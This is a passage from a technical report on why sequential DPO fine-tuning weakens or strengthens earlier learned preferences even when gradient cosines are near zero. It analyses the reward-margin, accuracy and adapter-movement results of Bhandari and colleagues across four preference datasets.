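# How Sequential Fine-Tuning Can Change Earlier Preferences Without Opposing Gradients

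## Sequential preference training and the usual explanation of forgetting

In preference training, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a judgement of which is better, and adjust a language model's parameters to make the better kind of answer more likely. They often do this more than once. The first round (Stage 1) might reward helpful answers, and the second (Stage 2) harmless ones. The preference trained in Stage 1 is called the earlier objective. After Stage 2, the model sometimes favours the responses preferred in Stage 1 less strongly, or on fewer prompts, than it did before. This decline is called a preference loss, which is different from the loss function that training minimises.

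Catastrophic forgetting, known since the late 1980s, occurs when a neural network learns a second task and gets worse at the first. The usual explanation is that training on the second task pushes the parameters in the direction opposite to the one the first task needs. This explanation can be tested, and recent measurements on preference training do not fit it well.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

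A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The common statistical model of such judgements, the Bradley–Terry model, gives every response a hidden score, its reward $r$, and lets the probability that people prefer one response to another depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

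A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%.

The older way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs. They then train the language model to produce answers with high reward, minus a penalty for straying from a reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this training. A constant $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalised problem has a known best solution: the probability of each response is its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and divided by a normalising constant $Z(x)$. Solving that equation for the reward gives

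$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x) + \log Z(x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. What remains of each reward is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as the implicit reward. Write $\hat r_w$ for its value on the chosen response and $\hat r_l$ for its value on the rejected one. The loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO) is then

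$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\hat r_w - \hat r_l)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the pairs in the dataset. The implicit reward is positive for a response that has become more probable than it was under the reference model. The penalty of the older method has not vanished either. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, it survives implicitly through the presence of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the formula.

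The update from each pair raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so both rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. Once the chosen response's reward is 3 higher than the rejected one's, the weight is below 0.05. Pairs that the model already orders correctly therefore soon contribute little, and the pairs it orders wrongly dominate. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output can become degenerate without this weighting.

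### Why objectives come one after another

Developers could put all preferences into a single training run. They often do not, for several reasons, some better than others.

The simplest reason for training in sequence is that the second objective did not exist during the first round. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that first learns to be generally helpful and harmless, and must later adapt to medicine, law or customer service, each with its own preferences. Retraining from scratch for each new domain would mean repeating all the earlier training.

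A second reason for training in sequence is that a single ranking combines several dimensions of quality. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Sequential Preference Optimization* that a concise summary may be better on brevity but worse on information, so which summary is "better overall" depends on how the annotator weighs the two. Comparing responses separately on each dimension avoids this problem. RLHF can use these separate comparisons, but it needs one reward model per dimension, and training with even one is difficult. Lou and colleagues therefore train one dimension per round and add a constraint that protects the earlier rounds, which plain DPO run twice lacks.

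The third reason for training in sequence is memory. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, observe that popular open models such as Llama 3 first undergo supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers to imitate) and then DPO. Optimising the two losses together takes considerably more memory. This argument is weaker for two rounds of DPO, whose data share a format and would mix easily. Fernando and colleagues also prove that, for some datasets, training first with DPO and then with supervised fine-tuning stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage runs. They do not establish how common such datasets are.

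The reference model for Stage 2 is usually the model as Stage 1 left it. Every implicit reward therefore starts again from zero, and the Stage 2 loss contains no term for how well the model still orders the Stage 1 pairs. The loss's penalty for moving away from the reference applies to responses in the Stage 2 data. Fernando and colleagues argue, for their own setting, that this type of penalty cannot prevent forgetting when the two stages draw on different data.

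Most academic experiments on the subject do not train the whole model. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method of Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. A language model consists largely of weight matrices. LoRA freezes each such matrix $W_0$ and adds a correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Here $B$ is tall and narrow, $A$ is short and wide, their shared inner dimension $r$ (the rank) is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling constant. Only $A$ and $B$ change in training. $A$ starts with random entries and $B$ with zeros, so the correction starts at zero. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 262,144 trainable numbers, about 1.6% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and training memory by a factor of three.

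LoRA protects the original weights by freezing them, but this does not protect the Stage 1 objective when Stage 2 resumes from the Stage 1 adapter. In that common setup, Stage 2 changes the same entries of $A$ and $B$ that store the earlier objective.

### Three measures of a preference

Saying that a preference has weakened requires a measure, and the choice of measure matters more than one might expect. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures.

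The reward margin of a pair is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, with the original base model as a fixed reference throughout:

$$\text{reward margin} = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right].$$

Fixing the reference keeps the scale the same at every checkpoint, even though the reference used in training changes. Relative preference accuracy is the share of pairs whose reward margin is positive, with ties counting half. The base model scores 50% by construction. The policy margin doesn't use the reference model. It is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) of the chosen response minus that of the rejected response.

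A pair can count as a success for relative preference accuracy while the model still favours the rejected response, because this accuracy measures improvement over the base model. In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the prompt asks how to reset a router. The chosen response has 20 tokens and a log-probability of −30 under the base model, and the rejected response has 10 tokens and a log-probability of −12. After Stage 1, the log-probabilities are −28 and −13. The gap between chosen and rejected has gone from −18 to −15, so the reward margin is $0.1 \times 3 = +0.3$ and the pair counts as a success. The policy margin, which compares log-probabilities per token, has risen from −0.3 to $-28/20 + 13/10 = -0.1$. It is still negative, so the model still assigns the rejected response a slightly higher probability per token.

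Suppose a second pair has a reward margin of +0.2 after Stage 1, and Stage 2 raises the router pair's margin to +1.2 and lowers the second pair's to −0.2.

| | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward margin, router pair | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Reward margin, second pair | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Mean reward margin | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Relative preference accuracy | 100% | 50% |

The mean margin has doubled and the accuracy has halved. One large gain outweighs a small loss in the mean, whereas accuracy counts only whether each pair's margin is positive. The two measures also moved in opposite directions in one of the runs by Bhandari and colleagues, where the mean margin for helpfulness rose from 0.622 to 1.230 while accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Whether such a model counts as having forgotten anything depends on which measure is used.

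### From opposed gradients to forgetting

The gradient of a loss is the list of its slopes, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes small steps the opposite way. Two losses on the same parameters have two gradients, $g_1$ for the earlier objective and $g_2$ for the later one, and the gradient cosine measures the angle between them:

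$$\cos(g_1,g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|}.$$

The numerator is the inner product, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A cosine of +1 means the gradients are aligned, 0 means they are orthogonal (at right angles), and −1 means they are exactly opposed. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) call two gradients conflicting when their cosine is negative. The corresponding case in sequential training is direct gradient opposition, where a step that improves the later objective worsens the earlier one to first order (as predicted from the slopes alone).

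A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, can show how opposing gradients cause forgetting. Let the earlier loss be $(a-3)^2$, and let Stage 1 stop a little short of the optimum, at $a=2$, $b=0$, where the loss is 1 and its gradient is $(-2, 0)$. Suppose first that the later loss is $a^2$, with gradient $(4, 0)$. The inner product of the two gradients is −8 and their cosine is −1. A gradient descent step on the later loss with learning rate 0.1 moves $a$ from 2 to 1.6, which lowers the later loss from 4 to 2.56 and raises the earlier loss from 1 to 1.96.

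Suppose instead that the later loss is $(b-2)^2$. Its gradient is $(0, -4)$ and the cosine is 0. The same step size moves $b$ from 0 to 0.4 and leaves $a$ unchanged. The later loss again drops from 4 to 2.56, but the earlier loss stays at 1 however long Stage 2 continues, because it does not depend on $b$ anywhere. Orthogonal gradients at a single point do not by themselves guarantee that the earlier loss will stay unchanged.

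The usual explanation generalises from cases of this type. Laid out in premises, it runs as follows:

1. Each step of Stage 2 moves the parameters against the gradient of the later loss.
2. If that gradient points against the gradient of the earlier loss, a small step raises the earlier loss.
3. If it does not, a small step leaves the earlier loss where it was or lowers it.
4. Stage 2 consists of nothing but such steps.
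5. So if the earlier loss is higher after Stage 2 than before, the two gradients pointed against each other along the way.

In the usual explanation, training on a new task causes forgetting when its gradient opposes the gradient of the earlier task. Premises 2 and 3 both come from the first-order Taylor estimate that a step of size $\eta$ changes the earlier loss by about $-\eta\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. In the opposed example, the estimated rise was 0.8 and the true rise was 0.96. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, used this estimate to build a training method that checks each proposed step against the gradients on stored examples of old tasks and corrects any step with a negative inner product. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) uses the same reasoning to explain why some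 streams of data cause forgetting and others do not.

There is good evidence that opposing gradients cause forgetting. The clearest comes from a very simple system, networks of adjustable electrical resistors. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied the second task from identical to the first to its exact reverse, with opposite targets on the same inputs. There was no forgetting when the tasks were identical and their gradients aligned, and the most when the tasks were reversed and their gradients opposed.

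Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, taught language models new facts and counted the previously correct answers they lost. Among questions whose gradients had a negative inner product with the gradient of the new material, they compared the third with the most negative values to the third with the least negative. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Qwen2.5 7B lost 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Most of their other comparisons look similar, but LLaMA3.2 3B lost 12.6% and 11.1% on medical questions, so near-orthogonality gave almost no protection there. They tested facts rather than preferences, and they ranked questions by the inner product, which also grows with the length of the gradients, rather than by the cosine.

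None of this establishes premise 3, on which the conclusion depends. The experiments support premise 2, that opposition is sufficient for forgetting, but inferring opposition from forgetting requires that it also be necessary. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato wrote only that a step with no negative inner product is "unlikely to increase the loss at previous tasks", and they assumed that the loss is close to linear over the step and that the stored examples represent the old task. In *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) recommend orthogonal steps to protect old predictions, but claim that these steps change the predictions least only locally. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat orthogonality as enough to preserve an old ability to first order, and explicitly deny that interference between gradients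 accounts for all the damage from later training. Premise 1 is also a simplification, since widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient for each parameter before taking a step.

Bhandari and colleagues found gradient cosines close to zero in all eight of their sequential DPO runs, including those in which the earlier preference clearly weakened. The usual explanation attributes forgetting to opposing gradients, so it cannot account for the weakening in those runs.

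There are six candidate explanations, and more than one may apply to the same run. First, the gradients may oppose each other, but this may have gone undetected, for instance because the measurement averaged over too few examples or too few points in training. Second, because of curvature, the earlier loss may be flat at first in the direction of the Stage 2 updates but rise further along. Third, training on the later objective may cause parameter drift, changing parameters or internal representations that the earlier objective relies on, even though the updates don't target them. Fourth, there may be a signal imbalance, where one dataset pushes the model so much harder than the other, or leaves so much larger a margin, that a strong preference overrides a weak one. Fifth, Stage 2 may alter general traits of the model's responses, such as their length or the readiness to refuse, and as a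 side effect change its preferences on earlier pairs. Sixth, Stage 2 contains no Stage 1 data, so nothing in the training corrects an earlier preference once it begins to weaken.

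## Preference changes measured under near-orthogonal updates

All the runs that the usual explanation cannot account for come from *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, which Bhandari and colleagues published in June 2026. They trained one model on two objectives in sequence, using four pairs of objectives in both orders, and tested both objectives after each stage. During Stage 2 they also compared gradients and measured how far the parameters moved. The earlier preference weakened in some runs and grew stronger in others.

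### Design

Bhandari and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Meta had already trained it to follow instructions and, through RLHF, to behave safely, as Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) note in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. The model therefore already had preferences before Stage 1, the first round of training that Bhandari and colleagues controlled. They trained rank-32 LoRA adapters on seven weight matrices in every layer, with 83.9 million trainable parameters, about 1% of the total. Every run used DPO with $\beta = 0.3$, a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$, one pass through the data per stage, and the same random seed.

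Stage 2 training started from the Stage 1 model and used it as the reference, but the evaluation used the original base model as its reference. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) trains a model on a single safety objective in three stages of increasing difficulty, and the reference changes between stages. Its evaluation uses no reference and counts how often the model gives the chosen response the higher log-probability. This measures the model's current preferences, including those it had before training, whereas comparison with a fixed base model measures only what training changed.

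The four settings differ in how the two objectives relate to each other.

**HH-RLHF** has separate data for helpfulness and harmlessness. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models. In some they asked for help and picked the more helpful response at each step. In others they tried to draw out harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, which is used as the rejected response in harmlessness training. The two sets therefore differ in both their prompts and the standard of judgement. Bhandari and colleagues found that the sets share less than 1% of their prompts and that no pair appears in both with its label reversed. They call this a distributional conflict.

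**PKU-SafeRLHF** also covers helpfulness and harmlessness, but Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) had the same pairs of responses judged on both. Bhandari and colleagues chose it for its strong safety signal, since many of their harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal-like response with a clearly unsafe one. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses, and it labelled 82.2% of the chosen ones unsafe. A chosen response is only the safer of the two, so it can still be unsafe. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless the 9,000 or so pairs that Bhandari and colleagues used contain a larger share of clear cases than the full dataset.

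**HelpSteer2** contains ratings from 0 to 4 on five attributes of each response. Bhandari and colleagues used two of these, verbosity (how much detail a response gives) and coherence (how well it hangs together), and paired two responses to the same prompt when their ratings differed by at least one point. Coherence offers a weak signal. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) report in *HelpSteer2* that its mean rating is 3.64, so most responses are near the top of the scale. Annotators also agreed less about coherence than verbosity (weighted kappa of 0.43 against 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement).

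The ratings in **UltraFeedback** come from GPT-4 instead of people. *UltraFeedback* (2023) defines a scale for instruction following from 1, for an irrelevant response, to 5, for one that meets every requirement. Bhandari and colleagues paired instruction following with honesty as an example of two objectives that should be compatible.

The settings also differ in the amount of training, which complicates comparisons. Stage 2 took about 281 optimiser steps in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, 58 or 69 in HelpSteer2, and 875 in UltraFeedback. The batch size was 32 pairs in the first three datasets and 8 in UltraFeedback, with the same learning rate in all four. If the UltraFeedback results differ from the HelpSteer2 results, the reason could be that UltraFeedback's objectives are compatible, or that the model received more than twelve times as many updates. Comparing the two orders within one dataset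 largely avoids this problem.

### What happened to the earlier objective

The table shows how much the earlier objective changed between the end of Stage 1 and the end of Stage 2, measured on pairs that Bhandari and colleagues held out of training. They held out 1,000 pairs for each objective in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, about 700 in UltraFeedback, and 527 for verbosity and 422 for coherence in HelpSteer2.

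| Dataset | Earlier → later objective | Change in mean reward margin | Change in mean policy margin | Pairs whose policy margin rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | harmless → helpful | −0.218 | −0.013 | 47.5% |
| HH-RLHF | helpful → harmless | −0.503 | −0.042 | 39.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | verbosity → coherence | −0.273 | +0.023 | 60.9% |
| HelpSteer2 | coherence → verbosity | −0.205 | +0.004 | 43.1% |
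| PKU-SafeRLHF | harmless → helpful | +2.859 | +0.080 | 71.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | helpful → harmless | +0.608 | +0.024 | 51.3% |
| UltraFeedback | instructions → honesty | +6.919 | +0.314 | 80.8% |
| UltraFeedback | honesty → instructions | +7.783 | +0.332 | 78.3% |

HH-RLHF provides the clearest case of preference loss. After harmlessness training, the helpful margin fell from 0.731 to 0.228, a loss of 69%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these margins correspond to a 68% and a 56% chance of ranking the chosen response above the rejected one. When helpfulness training came second, the harmless margin fell from 0.925 to 0.707, a loss of 24%. Both margins remained above zero, so on average the model still favoured the chosen responses more than the base model did. The two orders used similar amounts of data and the same settings, so unequal training does not explain why helpfulness lost so much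 more. However, the runs used a single seed, so it is unknown how much these figures would vary if the runs were repeated. Kumar and colleagues trained each of their models with three seeds for this reason.

The declines in HelpSteer2 are smaller and less certain. The coherence margin fell from 0.925 to 0.720 after verbosity training. The verbosity margin fell by 0.273 after coherence training, a drop of about 7% if verbosity reached a similar margin when trained first as when trained second (3.780). The mean policy margin, however, rose slightly in both orders.

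The two measures can disagree in this way because only the policy margin corrects for length. In a hypothetical pair, the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 100. If Stage 2 lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and that of the rejected response by 3, the reward margin changes by $0.3 \times (-4 + 3) = -0.3$. Per token, however, the chosen response loses 0.01 and the rejected one loses 0.03, so the policy margin rises by 0.02. These changes are about the size of those in the verbosity run. Whether the model lost any of its preference for verbosity therefore depends on whether the measure corrects for length, which is awkward because the preference is itself about length.

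In PKU-SafeRLHF, the harmlessness margin rose from 14.071 after Stage 1 to 16.930 after helpfulness training, while accuracy stayed at 95.9%. The Stage 1 margin was about fifteen times the corresponding figure in HH-RLHF. Bhandari and colleagues attribute the harmlessness preference's resistance to weakening to the strength of the safety signal.

In the opposite-order run on PKU-SafeRLHF, the mean helpful margin roughly doubled, but relative preference accuracy fell by 9.9 percentage points, so about a hundred fewer of the 1,000 test pairs beat the base model. This drop is well beyond the sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points for each accuracy figure. Bhandari and colleagues treat the accuracy as the better evidence here and count the run as a partial loss of helpfulness. The policy margin is inconclusive because it rose for 51.3% of pairs and fell for nearly all the rest.

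In stage 1 of the same run, training on helpfulness alone gave harmlessness a margin of 1.318 and an accuracy of 73.5%, both higher than the figures for helpfulness itself. Helpfulness training therefore improved harmlessness, but later harmlessness training lowered the accuracy for helpfulness, so positive transfer in one direction evidently does not guarantee it in the other.

On UltraFeedback, transfer was positive in both training orders. The margin for instruction following rose from 8.195 to 15.114 after honesty training, and the margin for honesty rose from 5.331 to 13.114 after instruction-following training. Accuracy rose much less, from 85.1% to 87.8% for instruction following and from 82.4% to 84.1% for honesty. After Stage 1, the model trained only on honesty scored 85.8% on instruction following, slightly more than the 85.1% scored by the model trained on instruction following.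 This suggests that the two sets of labels reflect nearly the same preference, so Stage 2 was close to a repeat of Stage 1.

### Which pairs changed

A mean can stay the same while individual pairs change a lot, so Bhandari and colleagues also tracked each pair. They sorted the test pairs by policy margin after Stage 1 and split them into four equal groups. They treat the margin as a rough measure of the model's confidence, and call the pairs with the lowest margins hard and those with the highest easy. The table shows each group's mean change in policy margin for the earlier objective, with losses as negative numbers.

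| Dataset, earlier → later objective | Lowest margins | Second quarter | Third quarter | Highest margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless → helpful | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → harmless | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity → coherence | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2, coherence → verbosity | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
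| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless → helpful | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful → harmless | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback, instructions → honesty | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback, honesty → instructions | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training in HH-RLHF, the model's confidence fell most on the pairs where it had been highest and did not change on the least confident quarter. In UltraFeedback, confidence also changed most on the most confident pairs, but it rose, by 0.805 and 1.027. Confidence on the harmlessness pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF also rose more where it had started higher.

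Bhandari and colleagues conclude that later training can act selectively, depending on the model's confidence in each pair. A simpler possible explanation for several of the runs is that Stage 2 multiplied every margin by the same number. With a factor of 1.5, a pair at 0.2 would gain 0.1 and a pair at 1.2 would gain 0.6. With a factor of 0.9, the same two pairs would lose 0.02 and 0.12. The highest margins would change most in both cases, even though all pairs were scaled equally. Uniform scaling would produce the broad pattern in UltraFeedback and in the harmlessness pairs of PKU-SafeRLHF. It cannot explain everything in the table; for example, the third quarter of the HH-RLHF helpfulness pairs had a smaller loss than the second. Evidence of selectivity would have to show that the confident pairs changed by a larger proportion of their margin, not just by a larger amount.

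It is also unclear how much of this confidence came from Stage 1. The policy margin is computed without a reference model, so the top quarter includes pairs that Llama ordered correctly before the experiment. When such a pair loses margin, the model may be losing something it learned in Meta's training rather than in Stage 1. Sorting the pairs by reward margin would separate the two sources.

### Gradients and adapter movement

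Bhandari and colleagues tested for direct gradient opposition by pausing Stage 2 at intervals and calculating the cosine between two gradients. One came from the current Stage 2 batch, and the other came from the DPO loss on a fixed batch of pairs for the earlier objective. Both covered only the LoRA parameters. The researchers restored the Stage 2 gradient before resuming training, so the measurement did not affect the run.

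They also compared the adapters at the end of the two stages. They concatenated all the entries of the $A$ and $B$ matrices into one vector, $S_1$ after Stage 1 and $S_2$ after Stage 2. The relative movement is the length of the displacement $S_2 - S_1$ divided by the length of $S_1$. The angle between $S_1$ and the displacement should show whether Stage 2 moved the adapter back along $S_1$, further out along it, or sideways.

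| Dataset, earlier → later objective | Stage 2 steps | Mean gradient cosine | Relative movement | Angle to Stage 1 adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, harmless → helpful | 281 | −0.004 | 9.19% | 90.4° |
| HH-RLHF, helpful → harmless | 281 | −0.007 | 9.14% | 90.4° |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity → coherence | 58 | 0.000 | 4.54% | 90.1° |
| HelpSteer2, coherence → verbosity | 69 | −0.002 | 5.12% | 90.1° |
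| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless → helpful | 281 | −0.003 | 9.31% | 90.1° |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful → harmless | 281 | +0.028 | 9.09% | 89.8° |
| UltraFeedback, instructions → honesty | 875 | +0.004 | 16.12% | 89.9° |
| UltraFeedback, honesty → instructions | 875 | −0.001 | 16.02% | 89.9° |

The mean cosines range from −0.007 to +0.028, or angles of 90.4 to 88.4 degrees. The two most negative values belong to HH-RLHF, where the loss was clearest, but with so few measurements per run, differences of a few thousandths may well be noise. Bhandari and colleagues point out that the largest value, +0.028, comes from a run in which the helpful margin rose, as one would expect if the gradients were slightly aligned, but helpful accuracy fell by 9.9 points in the same run. In UltraFeedback, where each objective plainly helped the other, the cosines were no further from zero than in HH-RLHF.

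Bhandari and colleagues state that they typically measured every 100 steps and that each run yielded between five and eight measurements. That interval allows eight measurements in UltraFeedback's 875 steps, but only two or three in a run of 281 steps, and a HelpSteer2 run ends after 58 steps. Five measurements in 58 steps would require an interval of about a dozen steps. Perhaps they used shorter intervals for the shorter runs, as "typically" allows, but it is unclear which parts of those runs the averages cover.

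The relative movement is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of Stage 2 steps. Each percentage divided by that square root is between 0.54 and 0.62 in all eight runs. If every step went in a random direction, the distance from the start would also grow roughly this way. The distance the adapter moved therefore seems to depend much more on the length of Stage 2 than on how the two objectives relate. It does not track preference loss either. The adapter moved furthest in UltraFeedback, where there was no preference loss, and equally far in both orders of HH-RLHF, where one loss was more than twice the other.

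A movement of 9% sounds small next to what Stage 1 had built, but the length of $S_1$ is a poor measure of what Stage 1 had built. In the standard implementation of the method of Hu and colleagues, the random starting entries of $A$ lie between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the width of the matrix's input, so their average square is $1/(3n)$. The zeros in $B$ add nothing to the length. At rank 32 an $A$ matrix has $32n$ entries, whose squares add up to about $32/3$, or 10.7. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and with seven adapters in each there are 224 such matrices. The expected length of the whole vector before any training is therefore

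$$\sqrt{224 \times 32/3} \approx 48.9.$$

Bhandari and colleagues report lengths between 48.8 and 49.4 after Stage 1. Nearly all of that length comes from the random starting point, so the percentages compare the Stage 2 movement mostly with random starting values. Readers can't tell from them whether Stage 2 moved the adapter as far as Stage 1 did.

The random start also pulls the angles toward 90 degrees. Suppose that Stage 1 moved the adapter by 9% of its length, at right angles to the starting point, and that Stage 2 then exactly reversed that movement. The cosine between $S_1$ and the displacement would be about −0.09, which is an angle of 95 degrees rather than 180. The measured angle of 90.4 degrees is therefore evidence against a wholesale reversal of Stage 1, but a modest reversal could go undetected.

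### The inference and its limits

Bhandari and colleagues infer from the cosines and angles that direct gradient opposition is probably not the main cause of the preference losses. They find the results more consistent with distributional drift, signal imbalance, indirect movement of the model's representations, and the absence of the earlier data in Stage 2. They do not list curvature as a possible cause, and they did not test the four listed causes against each other, since no run varied one while holding the rest fixed.

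They call their evidence "suggestive rather than causal". The experiments cover only LoRA training on one model at one size, and the gradient comparison relies on a single fixed batch for the earlier objective. They also warn that distances and angles between adapters depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. The model uses only the product $BA$, so doubling every entry of $B$ and halving every entry of $A$ leaves all outputs unchanged but changes the length and direction of the vector of raw entries. Comparing the products would avoid this but take a lot of memory for a model of this size.

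Other measurements also suggest caution about the cosines. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, also found near-orthogonal DPO gradients, between image understanding and image generation. Unlike Bhandari and colleagues, they compared successive batches from the same task as a baseline, and even those had mean cosines of only +0.040 and +0.006. Bach and colleagues obtained cosines of about 0.006 across all parameters of a model where a real correlation existed.

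Finally, all the results concern log-probabilities of responses that other models or people had written. Bhandari and colleagues did not have their models generate any answers, partly to avoid producing harmful text. A fall in the helpful margin from 0.731 to 0.228 means the model distinguishes less sharply between two given responses. The experiment did not measure whether the model's own answers became less helpful.

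## What a near-zero gradient cosine can and cannot rule out

Bhandari and colleagues conclude from near-zero gradient cosines that direct gradient opposition is probably not the main cause of preference loss. Whether this follows depends on how much the cosine contributes to a change in the earlier loss, and on how well a few small-batch readings estimate the relevant cosine. This report's own calculations, below, apply stated assumptions to their published figures.

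### Slope and curvature

Let $\theta_1$ be the parameters at the end of Stage 1, $\delta$ the displacement during Stage 2, and $L_1$ the earlier loss. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_1(\theta_1+\delta)-L_1(\theta_1)\;\approx\; g_1\cdot\delta \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H_1\,\delta .$$

Here $g_1$ is the earlier gradient at $\theta_1$, and the Hessian $H_1$ holds the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the parameters move. The slope term can be split further:

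$$g_1\cdot\delta = \|g_1\|\,\|\delta\|\,\cos(g_1,\delta).$$

The cosine is one of three factors in the slope term, so a cosine of exactly zero removes that term but leaves the curvature term unchanged. A random direction in a space of millions of parameters is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, yet moving along it can do great harm. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, added a random update to a language model, equal in size to its post-training update. Accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 60% to 5%.

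The expansion also shows that a cosine means something different late in Stage 2 than at the start. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, points out that after a displacement $\delta$ the earlier loss has a gradient of about $g_1 + H_1\delta$. A cosine measured before the first step tests whether the two objectives oppose each other initially, while one measured at step 200 also reflects any slope that curvature has created since. Bhandari and colleagues average their readings over the run, so their result does not separate initial opposition from slope created by curvature.

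The total change in the reward margin is the sum of its changes over all the steps, and for small steps each change is roughly the inner product of the margin's gradient and the step. If the mean margin fell, the steps on balance went against its gradient, except where the damage came from curvature within a single step, which a gradient taken at the start of that step misses. The falls in HH-RLHF therefore show that Stage 2 worked against the earlier preference at some point. The cosines can only help determine how strong this effect was and whether it was there from the beginning.

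The cosine is also uninformative if Stage 1 has fully converged. At an exact minimum the earlier gradient is zero, so its cosine with the later gradient is undefined, and a gradient estimated from a small batch is only sampling noise. Suppose two batches at that minimum give earlier gradients of $(0.02, -0.01)$ and $(-0.01, 0.03)$. If the later gradient is $(0,-4)$, the cosines are +0.45 and −0.95, and both reflect only noise. With two parameters, such large swings between batches may reveal the problem. With millions, the noise is nearly perpendicular to any later gradient, so a vanished earlier gradient looks just like an orthogonal one. In Kwapong's small image classifiers, the earlier task's remaining gradient was only 2–7% as long as the new task's when the model had learned the earlier task well.

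The measurement by Bhandari and colleagues largely escapes this problem. They computed the diagnostic loss for the earlier objective with the Stage 1 model as the reference. At the start of Stage 2 every pair therefore has a weight of 0.5, however well the model learned it in Stage 1. The gradient of the diagnostic loss is then

$$g_{\text{diag}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\nabla m,$$

where $m$ is the mean reward margin of the batch. This does not vanish when Stage 1 converges. It also makes the cosine more relevant than it might seem, because a negative value means that a plain gradient step on the later objective would lower the earlier objective's mean margin, which is the quantity that fell in HH-RLHF.

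### How much a small cosine can do

The largest fall came in the HH-RLHF run that trained helpfulness first and harmlessness second. The displacement was 9.14% of 48.85, or about 4.47, and the mean cosine was −0.007. If that cosine held between the margin's gradient and the whole displacement, the slope alone would account for the fall of 0.503 provided that

$$\|\nabla m\| = \frac{0.503}{0.007\times 4.47}\approx 16.$$

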